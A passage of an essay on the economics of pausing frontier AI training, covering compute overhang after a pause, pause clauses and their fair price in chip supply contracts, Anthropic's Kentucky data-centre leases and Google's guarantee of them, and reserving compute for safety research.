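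When the lab restarts, it would have no more compute than if it had not paused, and it would lack experience with the model it skipped. In return, its staff would have had 90 more days to study its existing models. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much they can learn from those models. Amodei thinks they can learn a great deal, but that a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about the risks from them.

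The restart could also be slower than the table implies. During the pause, a lab would use its chips to serve paying customers or rent them out, and like SpaceX, it could not take leased chips back at once. A government could also limit the size of the first training runs after a pause, which would remove most of the jump if the government could check how many chips each lab was using.

The length of a pause also affects how large an overhang builds up. For the first 12 to 18 months, chips that labs ordered before the pause would keep arriving. After that, labs that expected the pause to continue would order fewer, and chipmakers would expand more slowly. The overhang argument is therefore strongest against a pause of about a year that everyone expects to end. It hardly applies to Amodei's wait, since training would continue and the chips would stay in use. The new model itself would create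 a smaller overhang, because it could begin speeding up research on the day the wait ended. A rule could phase in its use for research.

### Contracts that would make waiting cheaper

A longer pause in training or serving would be expensive under 2026 contracts, but labs and suppliers could include a pause clause in new ones. The clause might let a customer suspend payments for up to 90 days if a government orders it to stop or an independent evaluator finds a serious danger. In the worked example, the take-or-pay customer pays $1 billion a month, or $60 billion over five years, so a 90-day suspension would cost its supplier $3 billion. If both sides thought there was a one-in-five chance that the clause would be used, a fair price for it would be $0.6 billion, or 1 percent of the contract.

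Adding the missed months to the end of the contract would make the clause even cheaper. If the pause comes halfway through the contract, the supplier loses $3 billion, then collects $3 billion about three years later for old chips that it could otherwise have rented out for around $0.6 billion. At 6 percent interest, that $2.4 billion gain is worth about $2 billion at the time of the pause, so the supplier's net loss is about $1 billion. If the clause has a one-in-five chance of being used, its fair price falls to $0.2 billion.

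Suppliers would probably charge more than this. A government order could affect all of a supplier's customers at once, so the supplier could not rely on some of them to keep paying. Its lenders would also have to accept late payments, and they were already nervous in late 2026. A customer running out of money might also look for a safety reason to suspend its rent, so someone other than the customer should decide when the clause applies. The large cloud companies could most easily offer such terms, but Google and Microsoft also sell AI products that compete with those of the labs they supply.

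Shorter contracts are a much worse bargain at 2026 prices. If flexible compute costs $2 billion a month and a five-year contract costs $1 billion a month, the flexible option is cheaper only for a lab that expects to be paused for more than six months of every year. A glut of compute would narrow the price gap and might make flexibility worth buying.

A lab can get some of the same benefit by renting buildings early and buying chips late. Anthropic's 20-year leases in Hawesville, Kentucky, provide about 401 megawatts for roughly $19 billion, according to *Whoever Cosigns AI's Rent Will Own Its Slowdown*. The rent averages about $79 million a month and does not begin until late 2027. Chips for the site would cost another $234 million a month at the prices in the worked example, so an empty building costs about a quarter as much as one filled with chips.

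However, Google's guarantee of those leases may discourage Anthropic from leaving the halls empty. For the first six years, Google cannot withdraw from a lease as long as its own chips in the building can draw at least half of the power reserved for Anthropic. Chips that Anthropic installed and then switched off should still count, but Google might be able to leave if the building were half empty. A guarantee that allowed for a delay in buying chips would make waiting cheaper.

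Reserving part of a cluster for safety research would not reduce a lab's bills. Setting aside 5 percent of the gigawatt in the example would cost $50 million a month. But it would make a pause more useful, because researchers could start work on the first day instead of waiting for chips. Leaving the reserve idle until then would waste most of the money, so a lab would do better to use it for safety work all the time and add more chips during a pause.

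Amodei said Anthropic's delay let the company move more people to security and monitoring, and that they found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That work needed staff more than chips. For the 14-day wait, the harder problem may be deciding which experiments count as safety research. A better method for catching a model's mistakes makes the model safer, but it could also help train a more capable one. The evaluators would have to judge which purpose an experiment served.
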